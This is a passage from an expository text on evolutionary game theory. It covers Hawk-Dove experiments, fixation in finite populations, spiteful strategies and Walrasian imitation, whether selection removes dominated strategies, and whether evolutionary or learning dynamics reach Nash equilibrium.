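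Roles can matter within one population too. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) expected mixed strategies in symmetric contests but thought that most real contests were probably asymmetric, for instance because one animal is larger. Suppose the contestants can tell who reached the prize first, and each is first half the time. A rule of playing Hawk when first and Dove when second earns 1 on average against itself, whereas always playing Hawk or always playing Dove earns 0.5 against it. The rule is therefore a strict equilibrium, and so an ESS, even though being first does not affect who would win a fight.

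### Hawk-Dove in the laboratory

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested whether people reach these outcomes. In their game, two Hawks got 0 each, two Doves got 9 each, and when a Hawk met a Dove, the Hawk got 15 and the Dove got 3. With these payoffs, a single population should settle at two thirds Hawks. If there are two populations and players meet only members of the other one, one population should become all Hawk and the other all Dove.

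The experimenters ran eight sessions of 20 two-minute periods, seven with 12 students and one with 10. The computer gave each student a random starting action, A or B, which the student could change at any time. Earnings accumulated second by second according to the average play of the student's opponents. For half of the periods the opponents were everyone else in the session, and for the other half they were only the members of the opposite group. The experimenters changed the arrangement midway without announcing it and kept the payoffs and the screen the same.

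| At the end of a period | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share playing Hawk | 67% | 69% | 50% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk play between the groups, in percentage points | 21 | 23 | 100 | 60 |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The observed figures are estimates from regressions on second-by-second play. With one population, Hawk play reached the predicted level within seconds and stayed there. Chance alone would produce the predicted gap of 21 points between two halves of such a small population. When the same students were placed in two populations, the groups' play diverged, although students in the group moving toward Dove could expect a payoff of 3 while their opponents got 15. The difference between the groups was still growing when the periods ended.

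The starting point helped determine which group became the Hawks. In 19 cases, the random starting actions put the groups on opposite sides of two thirds, in the same order as at the end of the previous period, and the previous outcome returned in 17. In 20 cases, the starting actions reversed the order, and the previous outcome returned in only 9.

In the single population, only about 60% of students were playing the better strategy at any moment, but students who chose the worse one lost little because the two strategies were earning almost the same. The data also suggest that many students specialised in one action instead of randomising.

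This is good evidence that ordinary adjustment can reach the outcome that evolutionary theory predicts, and that the pattern of meetings determines which outcome that is. The students could see the payoff table and their opponents' average choice, so the result is not evidence about players who know nothing. They also had two minutes of continuous feedback, whereas convergence was much weaker in the earlier experiments that Oprea and colleagues review, which had at most 70 rounds of simultaneous choices.

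### Luck in small populations

In a small population, chance can eliminate a good strategy or let a worse one take over. The usual model is the *Moran process*. At each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member, so the population size stays at N. The steps can also represent learning. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) describes a randomly chosen person who decides to change strategy and copies a teacher, with more successful teachers more likely to be copied.

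Without further mutation, one type eventually reaches *fixation*, the takeover of the whole population. If all types are equally fit, every individual alive today has the same chance of being the ancestor of the whole future population, so a single neutral mutant in a population of N reaches fixation with probability 1/N. Selection favours A replacing B if a single A player in a population of B players reaches fixation with probability greater than 1/N.

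Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, used this benchmark to study games. When there are i A players, let their fitness be fᵢ and that of the B players gᵢ. Whenever the number of A players next changes, the odds that it falls rather than rises are gᵢ to fᵢ. From these odds one can calculate the probability ρ that a single A player takes over:

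ρ = 1 / (1 + g₁/f₁ + (g₁g₂)/(f₁f₂) + … + (g₁⋯g_{N−1})/(f₁⋯f_{N−1}))

Suppose each strategy is the best reply to itself, so that A faces an invasion barrier. If the game has only a small effect on fitness and the population is large, the formula reduces to the *one-third rule*, under which selection favours A replacing B if the barrier is below one third. The barrier is below one third exactly when A earns more than B in a population where a third play A.

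The one third comes from how often each ratio appears in the sum. The ratio g₁/f₁ appears in all N − 1 terms after the 1, g₂/f₂ in N − 2, and so on down to one. A's payoffs when it is rare therefore count most, and the weight falls linearly towards zero as A approaches fixation. The payoff difference between the strategies also changes linearly with A's share, so its weighted average equals its value when that share is one third.

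Suppose two A players earn 3 each, two B players earn 1 each, and a mixed pair earns nothing, so the barrier against A is one quarter. In a population of ten, everyone meets everyone else, and fitness is 0.9 plus a tenth of the average payoff. A single A player starts with a lower fitness than the others, 0.9 against about 0.99. But it takes over with probability 10.9%, compared with 10% for a neutral mutant. A single B player among A players takes over only 5% of the time. Selection therefore favours replacing B with A, even though B is a strict equilibrium and an ESS. If two A players earned 2 each, as in the original game, the barrier would be exactly one third, and weak selection would neither help nor hinder A.

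The advantage in this example is small, and the mutant still fails about nine times in ten, but it can get over the barrier without a coordinated group. Nowak and colleagues were interested in tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. With the payoffs in the earlier table and an average of ten rounds, its barrier against constant defectors is one seventeenth. Under weak selection, a single tit-for-tat player then has a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant in any population of four or more. In large populations, an average of more than three rounds is enough.

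Strong selection can make takeovers more likely. Suppose incumbents earn 10 against each other and nothing against mutants, while mutants earn 9 against incumbents and an enormous amount against each other. If fitness equals payoff, a single mutant takes over with a probability of up to 9/19, about 47%. It only has to reproduce once before it dies, because two mutants earn so much from each other that they are almost certain to take over. For any fixed set of payoffs, though, the chance of replacing a strict equilibrium falls to zero as the population grows.

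Nowak and colleagues therefore define an ESS separately for each population size. For a strategy to be an ESS in a population of size N, a single mutant must have lower fitness than the incumbents and a chance of fixation below 1/N. A strategy can therefore be stable at one population size and unstable at another. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues count eight possible patterns of selection between two strategies in finite populations, compared with three in infinite ones, in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*. In one of Nowak and colleagues' examples, strategy B dominates strategy A, but only A is stable in populations of up to 17, and luck alone cannot explain why selection would protect it.

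### When it pays to harm a rival

In a small population, a player can get ahead by lowering her competitors' payoffs. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) showed that an ESS in a finite population is "spiteful" in this sense, and more so the smaller the population is.

The simplest case is a population of two. Each player starts with 5 and can perform an act that lowers her own total by 1 and her rival's by 2.

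| | Other harms | Other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | 2, 2 | 4, 3 |
| **Refrain** | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |

Harming is strictly dominated, since it always costs the player who does it 1. But if one player harms and the other refrains, the one who harms gets 4 and the other gets 3. If the player with the higher payoff is more likely to leave a copy, harming spreads, and both players end up with 2 instead of 5.

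When players meet in pairs, a larger population spreads the damage from one harmful player over more rivals. Each of the N − 1 others loses 2/(N − 1) on average, while the harmful player still loses 1. These losses are equal with three players, and with more than three the harmful player loses more than each rival does on average. This is Hamilton's rule with negative assortment. Nobody can meet herself, so in a finite population a player is less likely to meet her own type than players of other types are. The difference in probability is −1/(N − 1), which is negligible among a million players but equals −1 between two.

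A larger population gives less protection against invasion when an act harms every rival at once. Competition between firms often works this way, because one firm's extra output lowers the price for all of them. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, used this point against Friedman's claim that firms must maximise profit to survive. A firm large enough to affect the market can give up some profit, hurt its profit-maximising competitors more than itself, and become more likely to survive than they are.

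Economists usually analyse such a market with the *Cournot* model, in which firms choose quantities at the same time and the price adjusts until buyers take the total. In the Cournot-Nash outcome, each firm's quantity maximises its own profit given the quantities of the others. Suppose there are two firms, each unit costs 1 to make, and the price is 13 minus total output. In the Cournot-Nash outcome, each firm then makes 4 units, sells them at a price of 5, and earns a profit of 16.

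If one firm tries 5 units, the price falls to 4. Its own profit falls to 15, but its rival's falls to 12. A rival that copies the more profitable firm will also make 5 units, and both will earn 10. If one of them then tries 6 units, it earns 6 while the other earns 5, so the other copies it again. At 6 units each, the price equals the unit cost of 1 and profits are zero. This is the competitive, or *Walrasian*, outcome, which would arise if each firm ignored its own effect on the price.

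The process stops there. If one firm went on to 7 units, it would lose 7 while its rival lost 6, so the rival would not copy it. Either firm could raise its profit from 0 to 9 by cutting output to 3, but its rival would then earn 18, because the firm that sells more earns more whenever the price exceeds the unit cost. The firm that cut its output would then copy its rival and return to 6 units.

Vega Redondo proved the general result in *The evolution of walrasian behavior* (1996), a working paper that *Econometrica* published the following year. When a fixed number of identical firms tend to copy the most successful one and occasionally experiment, the competitive outcome is the only one that survives in the long run as experiments become rare. Schipper extended the result to other games, including games with a shared resource, in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2004).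 Buyers benefit when firms ignore their effect on the price, but fishers who ignore their effect on a shared stock harm the fishery.

The result depends on firms comparing themselves with rivals in the same market. Suppose there were many separate markets with two firms each, all making 4 units. A firm that switched to 5 would earn 15 to its rival's 12, but firms in the other markets would still earn 16. An imitator who looked across all the markets would copy the firms earning 16, and the Cournot-Nash quantity would survive. Selection favours higher relative payoff within the group whose members compete to be copied, so harming others helps a strategy spread only if they belong to that group.

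The theorem also requires the firms to have the same costs. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that with even the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all firms make the same quantity occurs some of the time in the long run. A firm may earn the most only because its costs are low, and rivals that copy its output still have their own higher costs. Yet in their experiments testing this, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well. Friedman, Huck and colleagues find in other experiments that subjects are drawn to imitation only at first, so the prediction may fail once players have had time to learn how much profit they lose by copying.

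## Whether selection removes dominated strategies

At a minimum, a rational player avoids strictly dominated strategies, since no belief about her opponents would justify playing one. If selection can't remove these strategies, it is unlikely to bring a population to equilibrium. Dominated strategies can spread when players mostly meet their own type, or when a population is so small that harming rivals is an advantage. Selection is most likely to remove them in large populations with random meetings, where neither condition holds.

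### The elimination theorem

Suppose strategy j earns less than strategy i whatever the others do. Under the replicator equation, the share of i grows at the rate uᵢ − ū and the share of j at the rate uⱼ − ū. The logarithm of the ratio of the two shares changes at the difference between these rates, so the population average cancels:

d/dt ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) = uᵢ − uⱼ

If j always earns 0.1 less than i, the log ratio rises by 10 in 100 units of time, so j's share relative to i's falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

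In most games the gap varies with the mix of strategies, but when players meet at random, it is an average of the gaps against each pure strategy, so it never falls below the smallest of these, ε. The ratio xⱼ/xᵢ therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt). Since xᵢ cannot exceed 1, xⱼ goes to zero.

The proof requires i to be present at the start, but the population need not converge. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, states the result for a population whose opponents may behave in any way. The size of the gap determines how long elimination takes. If i and j are the only strategies and the gap is 0.1, j takes about 92 units of time to fall from 99% of the population to 1%. With a gap of 0.001, it takes about 9,200, and the game may have changed by then.

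The result also extends to repeated elimination. Once a dominated strategy has become rare, any strategy that is dominated in its absence starts to lose ground too. Loginov (2019), in *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics*, gives an example:

| Payoff to the row player | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **B** | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **C** | 1 | 0 | 2 |

C always earns 1 less than B. B earns more than A while C makes up over a quarter of the population, and less than A once C's share falls below that. Suppose 98% of the population start with C and 1% with each of the others. Under the replicator equation, B outgrows A until around time 6, when there are about 100,000 B players for every A player. A then recovers, overtakes B at around time 18, and eventually makes up almost the whole population. In a population of ten thousand, though, A would probably have died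 out before it could recover.

Each further round of elimination takes more time under selection, whereas players who reason need more knowledge. Dixon and Somma apply repeated elimination in *The evolution of consistent conjectures* to firms that meet in pairs and hold different beliefs about how a rival will respond to them. If more profitable beliefs spread, only a small set survives, including the one that matches how rivals actually respond.

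The theorem also doesn't depend on the exact rates in the replicator equation. A process is *monotonic* if strategies with higher payoffs always have higher growth rates per user. The same proof works for these processes, with the difference between two growth rates replacing the payoff gap. Viossat credits the result for the replicator equation to Akin in 1980 and the result for monotonic processes to Nachbar in 1990. Samuelson and Zhang developed it further in 1992. Monotonic processes include the standard models of imitation, in which a player meets someone at random and uses payoffs to decide whether to copy them.

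Some processes that are not monotonic also eliminate dominated strategies. Loginov studies players who compare their latest payoff with that of one randomly chosen person and copy that person if he or she earned more. Suppose A earns 10 against A and nothing against B, while B always earns 3. When 40% of the population play A, A players earn 4 on average, more than B players, yet A shrinks because most A players have just earned nothing and will copy any B player they compare themselves with. Loginov proves that this rule still eliminates every strategy that another pure strategy strictly dominates.

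### When only a mixture is better

Sometimes no single strategy dominates a bad one, but a mixture does. Suppose the opponents alternate between playing Left and playing Right:

| Payoff to the row player | Against Left | Against Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 9 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 9 |

Tossing a coin to choose between Top and Bottom earns 5 on average against either action, so it strictly dominates Middle. If growth rates equal payoffs, Top and Bottom grow at an average rate of 5 and Middle at 4.9, so Middle disappears. But if growth equals the square root of the payoff, perhaps because extra food adds fewer offspring the more an animal has already eaten, Top and Bottom grow at an average rate of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, while Middle grows at about 2.2 and takes over. The process is still monotonic, but nobody in the population plays the mixture. Top and Bottom players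 each have good and bad spells, and the bad spells lower their growth by more than the good ones raise it.

Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, identified the extra condition that rules this out, *convex monotonicity*. Whenever a mixture earns more than a pure strategy, the average growth rate of the strategies in the mixture, weighted by their probabilities, must exceed the growth rate of the pure strategy. If growth depends only on a strategy's own payoff, each extra unit of payoff must add at least as much growth as the one before. They show that the condition is sufficient for elimination and essentially necessary. The replicator equation only just meets it, since each unit of payoff adds the same amount of growth. Where the condition fails, the population's own dynamics can make the opponents alternate. In Hofbauer and Weibull's example,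 three strategies form a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors, and the population's cycling among them keeps alive a fourth strategy that is worse than an equal mixture of the three.

Discrete generations cause the same problem even if payoffs translate directly into offspring. If the opponents switch between Left and Right every generation, Top and Bottom each multiply by 9 × 1 = 9 over two generations, while Middle multiplies by 4.9 × 4.9, or about 24, and so takes over. Because growth compounds, it depends on the average logarithm of the payoff, which gives a steady payoff an advantage over a variable one. Dekel and Scotchmer used this effect in *On the Evolution of Optimizing Behavior* (1992) to show that a strategy that is never a best reply can survive when players inherit only pure strategies.

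The problem disappears if each generation changes the population's makeup only slightly. If everyone received an extra 100 whatever happened in the game, Top and Bottom would multiply by 109 × 101 = 11,009 over two generations and Middle by 104.9 × 104.9, or about 11,004, so Middle would die out. Middle would also die out if players could inherit the strategy of tossing a coin between Top and Bottom, because a large group of coin-tossers would earn 5 on average in every generation and multiply by 25 over two. Dekel and Scotchmer find that when mixed strategies are heritable, only *rationalizable* strategies survive, meaning those a player could justify by some belief about rational opponents.

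They also find that optimisers, who inherit a rule of choosing the best reply to the previous generation's population, need not drive out players with a fixed strategy. If opponents switched between Left and Right every generation, for example, an optimiser would play Top after seeing Left, then meet Right, and earn 1 every time.

Strategies that are strictly dominated by another pure strategy die out in all of these examples. They leave fewer offspring than that strategy in every generation, so compounding only widens the gap.

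### When players can take up unused strategies

In the processes described so far, a strategy can spread only if someone already uses it. Biologists would call this selection without mutation, and economists call such processes *imitative dynamics*. In *innovative dynamics*, players can also adopt strategies that no one currently uses. In the Smith dynamic, for example, a player picks a strategy at random from the full list and switches to it with a probability proportional to how much more it currently earns than her own.

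Being able to try anything might seem to make selection more effective. But Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, proved that a process fails to eliminate strictly dominated strategies in some games if it meets four conditions:

- **Continuity:** small changes in payoffs or in the mix of strategies cause only small changes in how the population moves.
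- **Positive correlation:** whenever the population is changing, growth and payoffs are positively correlated across strategies.
- **Nash stationarity:** the population comes to rest only at a Nash equilibrium.
- **Innovation:** if the population is not at a Nash equilibrium and an unused strategy is a best reply, some players start to use it.

None of these conditions looks irrational, and the second works against bad strategies. A bad strategy can still survive, as a variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors shows. In this variant, a loss subtracts more from a player's payoff than a win adds, and there is a fourth strategy, Twin, which is a copy of Scissors whose payoff is always d lower.

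| Payoff to the row player | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Twin** | −2 − d | 1 − d | −d | −d |

Under the Smith dynamic, players in this game keep cycling from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. If d is zero, Scissors and Twin are identical. Players then switch to each at the same rate, and users of each are equally likely to leave. The strategy with more users therefore loses more of them, and the two shares become equal.

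When d is 0.1 and almost everyone plays Paper, Scissors earns about 1, Twin about 0.9 and Paper about 0. For every ten Paper players who move to Scissors, nine move to Twin. Twin players also move to Scissors, but slowly, because they gain only 0.1. Before many of them have moved, Rock becomes the best reply and players start to leave both Scissors and Twin. Once Paper is common again, many of its players move to Twin. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that if d is small enough, Twin's share exceeds one sixth infinitely often from most starting points.

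This result depends on the cycling. If play settled down, payoffs would stop changing, and even players who follow simple rules would eventually leave Twin for Scissors. Because play keeps cycling, a strategy that is never the best can go on attracting players whose current strategy earns less.

The proof for all processes that meet the four conditions uses a more elaborate game, designed to make every one of them cycle. The *best response dynamic*, a well-known innovative process, violates continuity, so the theorem does not cover it. Players who revise their strategy under this dynamic always switch to the exact best reply, so nobody moves to a dominated strategy. But this requires them to respond to arbitrarily small differences in payoff. Hofbauer and Sandholm find that Twin survives in significant numbers under a smoothed version, in which players usually choose the best reply but sometimes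 make mistakes.

The positive result for imitation is also fragile. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two identical strategies never changes, so even a tiny payoff gap moves it steadily in favour of the better one. Hofbauer and Sandholm combine nine parts of the replicator equation with one part of the Smith dynamic. Identical strategies then move towards equal shares, and if one is made slightly worse than the other, it still survives.

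One objection is that a person who saw that Twin was always worse than Scissors would stop playing it. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but doubt that people can always see this in large, complicated games, where they would have to compare the two payoffs in every possible state of the population. The selection argument cannot rely on such insight either, since it is meant to work without it.

### When imitators favour rare or common strategies

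Dominated strategies die out in standard models of imitation but can survive in models of innovation. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Imitation Dynamics*, argue that this contrast comes from a special assumption in the imitation models. These models assume that players meet one person at random, so the chance that they consider a strategy equals its share of the population. Other ways of finding someone to copy are just as plausible, and many favour rare or common strategies.

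For instance, a player may learn little from people who already use her strategy. Suppose that if the first person she meets uses it too, she tries once more to find someone who uses another. She then adopts the strategy she finds with a probability proportional to its payoff. There are two strategies, one that always earns 10 and one that always earns 9.

When the worse strategy is rare, its users almost always meet someone with the better one on the first attempt, so a second attempt makes little difference. Users of the better strategy usually meet another user of it first, and a second attempt nearly doubles their chance of finding the worse one. This outweighs the difference in payoff. If x is the share of the population using the worse strategy, switching in the two directions balances when 9(2 − x) = 10(1 + x), so x settles at about 42%. Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that with up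 to m attempts, the worse strategy survives whenever it earns more than 1/m of what the better one does.

Copying the majority can have a more extreme effect. Suppose each player meets three others, considers the strategy that most of them use, and again adopts it with a probability proportional to its payoff. If more than about 55% of the population starts with the worse strategy, everyone ends up using it and earns 9 instead of 10.

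These players never compare the new payoff with their own, so some of them switch to a strategy that earns less. If they switched only to strategies that earn more, the better of two strategies with fixed payoffs would always win. But Mertikopoulos and Viossat prove that dominated strategies can survive even under this rule in games where play keeps cycling. The dominated strategy's share can stay close to one half if players are biased towards rare strategies, and close to 100% if they are biased towards common ones.

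### How large a gap can survive

In each of these failures, something other than a higher payoff gives the worse strategy an advantage. With discrete generations, the advantage comes from having a steady payoff, and in the later examples it comes from being rare or common. The worse strategy survives if this advantage outweighs its lower payoff.

An advantage for rare strategies is particularly effective at preserving a dominated strategy because the advantage grows as the strategy declines. Suppose that in each unit of time 0.1% of the population adopts a dominated strategy, however few people already use it, while 10% of its users abandon it. The strategy then settles at 1% of the population. If only 1% of its users leave, because the payoff gap is smaller, it settles at 10%. In the standard models of imitation, by contrast, fewer people adopt a strategy as its users become fewer, so a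 dominated strategy keeps declining.

The theorems guarantee survival only when the payoff gap is small enough, but they give no threshold. Hofbauer and Sandholm therefore simulated the game with Twin under the Smith dynamic and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic. In the latter, players compare a strategy's payoff with the population average instead of with their own payoff.

| Twin's share repeatedly reaches at least | Largest gap d, Smith | Largest gap d, Brown–von Neumann–Nash |
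|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.22 |

The other payoffs in the game run from −2 to 1, so a gap of 0.31 is about a tenth of that range. Twin can survive with larger gaps under the Smith dynamic because players who are doing very badly switch to it even when it earns less than the average.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat report similar magnitudes for imitators who make up to four attempts to meet someone using a different strategy and switch only if that strategy earns more. In a game with payoffs close to 0 or 1 and opponents whose behaviour swings back and forth, the dominated strategy averages about 20% of the population when the gap is 0.05 and about 10% when it is 0.1.

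### Weakly dominated strategies

A weakly dominated strategy can survive even under the replicator equation, without any such advantage, because selection may remove the opponents against whom it earns less. Another of Loginov's games shows how:

| Payoff to the row player | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **B** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weakly dominates B, because it earns more against C and the same otherwise. The log ratio of A to B therefore rises at a rate equal to C's share. But C is strictly dominated and dies out exponentially, so the total rise is finite. If each strategy starts with a third of the population, B ends with about 41%, because it gains more from C's decline than it loses to A. If something kept C at 1% of the population, the log ratio would keep rising at a rate of 0.01, and B would disappear.

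Threats can survive in the same way once nobody gives their holders a reason to carry them out. This can happen in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse. However, Bernergård and Mohlin's *Evolutionary Selection against Iteratively Weakly Dominated Strategies* gives conditions under which a class of monotonic processes does select against such strategies, and applies them to auctions and price competition between two firms.

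### Which mistakes selection removes

Selection therefore does not always eliminate irrational behaviour, even of the simplest kind. The elimination theorem shows that a strictly dominated strategy disappears if a better pure strategy is present and differences in growth follow differences in payoff. This is a substantial result because it holds in every game and does not require equilibrium. Clones in a fixed environment with no mutation come close to meeting its conditions, but people who choose whom to copy, or who try things for themselves, may not.

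Hofbauer and Sandholm describe the elimination results as knife-edge cases. They are right about the claim that selection removes every dominated strategy in every game, because a slight change in how players revise their strategies can make it false. But this does not imply that large mistakes usually survive. When players only occasionally try unused strategies, a strategy with a large payoff gap should remain rare, as in the example where a thousandth of the population takes it up. Under the Smith dynamic, a Twin that earns 0.31 less peaks at about 10% of the population, so it directly lowers the average payoff by at most about 0.03.

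Popularity is a more serious problem because it can keep a mistake in place when everyone makes it. In the example of following the crowd, the whole population loses a tenth of its payoff, and almost nobody will consider a newcomer's better strategy. The survival of a common practice is therefore weak evidence that it is good, unless people would also copy a rare practice that earned more.

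## Whether selection leads to equilibrium

Most games have no dominated strategies, so a process that removed all of them would usually leave the outcome undetermined. To justify the usual predictions of game theory, selection would also have to take a population to a Nash equilibrium. There are good theorems about where a population ends up if it settles down, but whether it settles down depends on the game and on how players adjust.

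### Where a population can settle

The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory consists of four results that link Nash equilibria to the *rest points* of the replicator equation, the mixes of strategies that selection leaves unchanged.

Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. At an equilibrium, every strategy in use earns the average payoff, so no share changes. The converse is false. If everyone cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shares don't change either, because there are no defectors to spread.

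Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close. If a rest point is not an equilibrium, some unused strategy would earn more than the average. Once a few players adopt that strategy, its share grows exponentially for as long as the population stays near the rest point, so the population must eventually move away.

If a population starts with every strategy present and settles down, it settles at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that it settled at a point where some strategy earned 0.1 more than the average. Once the population was close enough to that point, the strategy would always earn at least 0.05 more than the average. Its share would then grow by at least 5% per unit of time and eventually exceed 1, which is impossible.

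A strict equilibrium attracts all nearby states. If a strategy is the only best reply to itself, it still earns more than every other strategy when a few players use something else, so the other strategies become rarer and the population returns to the equilibrium.

These results require only weak assumptions about the selection process. Weibull reports that if a population settles down under a smooth process, it settles at an equilibrium, provided that whenever some strategies earn more than the average, at least one of them grows. Mailath regards settling only at equilibria as a minimum requirement for a model of social learning. If behaviour settled anywhere else, a better strategy would remain available in an unchanging environment, and somebody should eventually find it.

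An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) also attracts nearby states. Suppose the ESS plays each pure strategy i with probability pᵢ, and a share xᵢ of the population plays i. The sum of pᵢ ln xᵢ over the strategies the ESS uses is highest when the population's mix matches the ESS. Under the replicator equation, this sum changes at a rate equal to the ESS's expected payoff against the current population minus the population's average payoff. Near the ESS that difference is positive, so the sum rises and the population moves towards the ESS.

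Some states attract the population without being an ESS, however. In this game, the only equilibrium is a mix of 1/6 A, 4/9 B and 7/18 C:

| Payoff to the row player | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| **C** | 5 | 0 | 4 |

C mutants earn as much against the mix as the mix earns against itself, about 2.39. Against each other the mutants earn 4, while the mix earns only 3.78 against them, so the mix fails the ESS test. Yet a population that starts near the mix spirals back to it, because extra C players raise the payoff to B players, who spread and limit C's growth. The ESS test compares the mutants with a fixed mixture, whereas selection can change the proportions within it. Mailath notes that the discrepancy disappears if individuals can inherit mixed strategies. An equilibrium then attracts nearby states exactly when it is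 an ESS.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors

All of these results apply to populations that settle down or start near a suitable state. Rock-Paper-Scissors shows what can happen in other populations. A win adds w to a player's payoff, a loss subtracts l, and a tie adds nothing. The only equilibrium is an equal mix of the three strategies, whatever the values of w and l.

To see whether selection leads there, multiply the three shares together and call the product P. It is highest at the equal mix and falls to zero when any strategy disappears. The replicator equation gives

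d/dt ln P = (w − l)(1 − 3(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁))

The second bracket is zero at the equal mix and positive everywhere else, so the sign of w − l decides the outcome.

| Payoffs | What happens to P | What the population does |
|---|---|---|
| A win gains more than a loss costs | Rises | Spirals in to the equal mix |
| A win gains exactly what a loss costs | Stays constant | Circles forever on a closed orbit |
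| A win gains less than a loss costs | Falls | Spirals outwards |

On an outward spiral, nearly everyone plays Rock, then Paper, then Scissors, and each spell lasts longer than the last. If a loss lowers a player's payoff by twice as much as a win raises it, each spell is eventually twice as long as the one before. In a finite population, one strategy soon dies out. If that is Rock, Scissors then defeats Paper, and everyone ends up playing Scissors. This is a rest point but not an equilibrium, since a single Rock player would win every encounter. Cycles like these can also let dominated strategies survive under some of the processes described earlier.

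A well-known example in nature is the side-blotched lizard of California, which the biologists Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported on in 1996. The males come in three types. Orange-throated males are aggressive, hold large territories and displace blue-throated males. Blue-throated males hold smaller territories and guard their mates against yellow-throated males, which resemble females and sneak into the orange males' territories. Sinervo and Lively estimated each type's mating success from field data, found that each could invade one of the others when rare, and predicted that their frequencies would oscillate. The frequencies did oscillate over six years, but that was only about one full cycle, which is too short to distinguish a closed orbit from a slow spiral in either direction.

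### When the average is an equilibrium but play is not

A population that never reaches equilibrium can still match one on average. Suppose its mix of strategies follows a closed orbit on which no strategy's share comes close to zero. The logarithm of each share then stays within fixed limits. This logarithm changes at the rate uᵢ − ū, the strategy's payoff minus the population average, so that difference must average zero over a long period. Every strategy therefore earns the same average payoff in the long run. When individuals meet at random, a strategy's average payoff over time equals its payoff against the average mix. All strategies therefore do equally well against the average mix, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

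Over the long run, the population plays Rock, Paper and Scissors a third of the time each, as theory predicts, but it still passes through mixes that rational players would exploit. Suppose that at some moment 60% play Rock and 20% play each of the others. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, a newcomer who saw this could play Paper and earn an average of 0.4 per encounter, whereas nobody could earn more than 0 at the equilibrium.

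*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists proofs that time averages can converge even when play itself diverges, cycles or is chaotic. When play spirals outward in Rock-Paper-Scissors, the averages don't converge either, because the latest stretch of play always makes up a large part of the whole history.

### Chaos, and how common it is

In a chaotic process, two populations that start almost identically soon behave quite differently, so nobody can predict their play far ahead. Chaos can arise without randomness, even in a simple game. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that it can occur in Rock-Paper-Scissors between two players who learn by a version of the replicator equation. They changed only the payoffs for ties, so that one player gains from a tie and the other loses the same amount. The game is still zero-sum, with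 three actions for each player.

Chaos is more likely in larger games. In 2013 Tobias Galla and Farmer generated two-player games with random payoffs and 50 actions per player. Their players gave more weight to actions that had done well, or would have done well, and gradually forgot old results. Depending on the settings, play converged to a single state, converged to one of many states, or remained chaotic. Chaos was common when the players' interests were opposed and their memories were long. In 2018 James Sanders, Farmer and Galla extended the analysis to games with many actions and more than two players. They found that the range of settings in which learning converges to a single state shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows.

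Milionis and colleagues cite Sanders, Farmer and Galla as evidence that chaos is typical. The evidence is good for this family of learning rules and for games with random payoffs, but real games often have more structure, such as a shared interest in coordinating, which makes convergence easier.

Other rules also reach equilibrium much more often in random games. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) considers games with many players, each of whom has relatively few actions. It proves that one simple rule reaches a pure equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. About 63% of large games have one when payoffs are independent random draws. So neither chaos nor convergence is typical of large games in general, and predicting whether play will converge requires knowing how the players adjust as well as which game they are playing.

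### Players who know only their own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no rule in a large class leads to equilibrium in every game. These rules are *uncoupled*, meaning that each player's adjustment may depend on what everyone is currently doing and on her own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Selection in separate populations is uncoupled because, for example, the growth of a strategy among buyers depends only on what buyers earn. The proof does not assume that players move towards better strategies or behave sensibly in any other way.

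Their simplest example has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to choose differently from player 2, player 2 differently from player 3, and player 3 differently from player 1. Each player's payoff is about 1 if they succeed and 0 if they don't. If the payoff for success is always exactly 1, then in the only equilibrium everyone chooses each action half the time.

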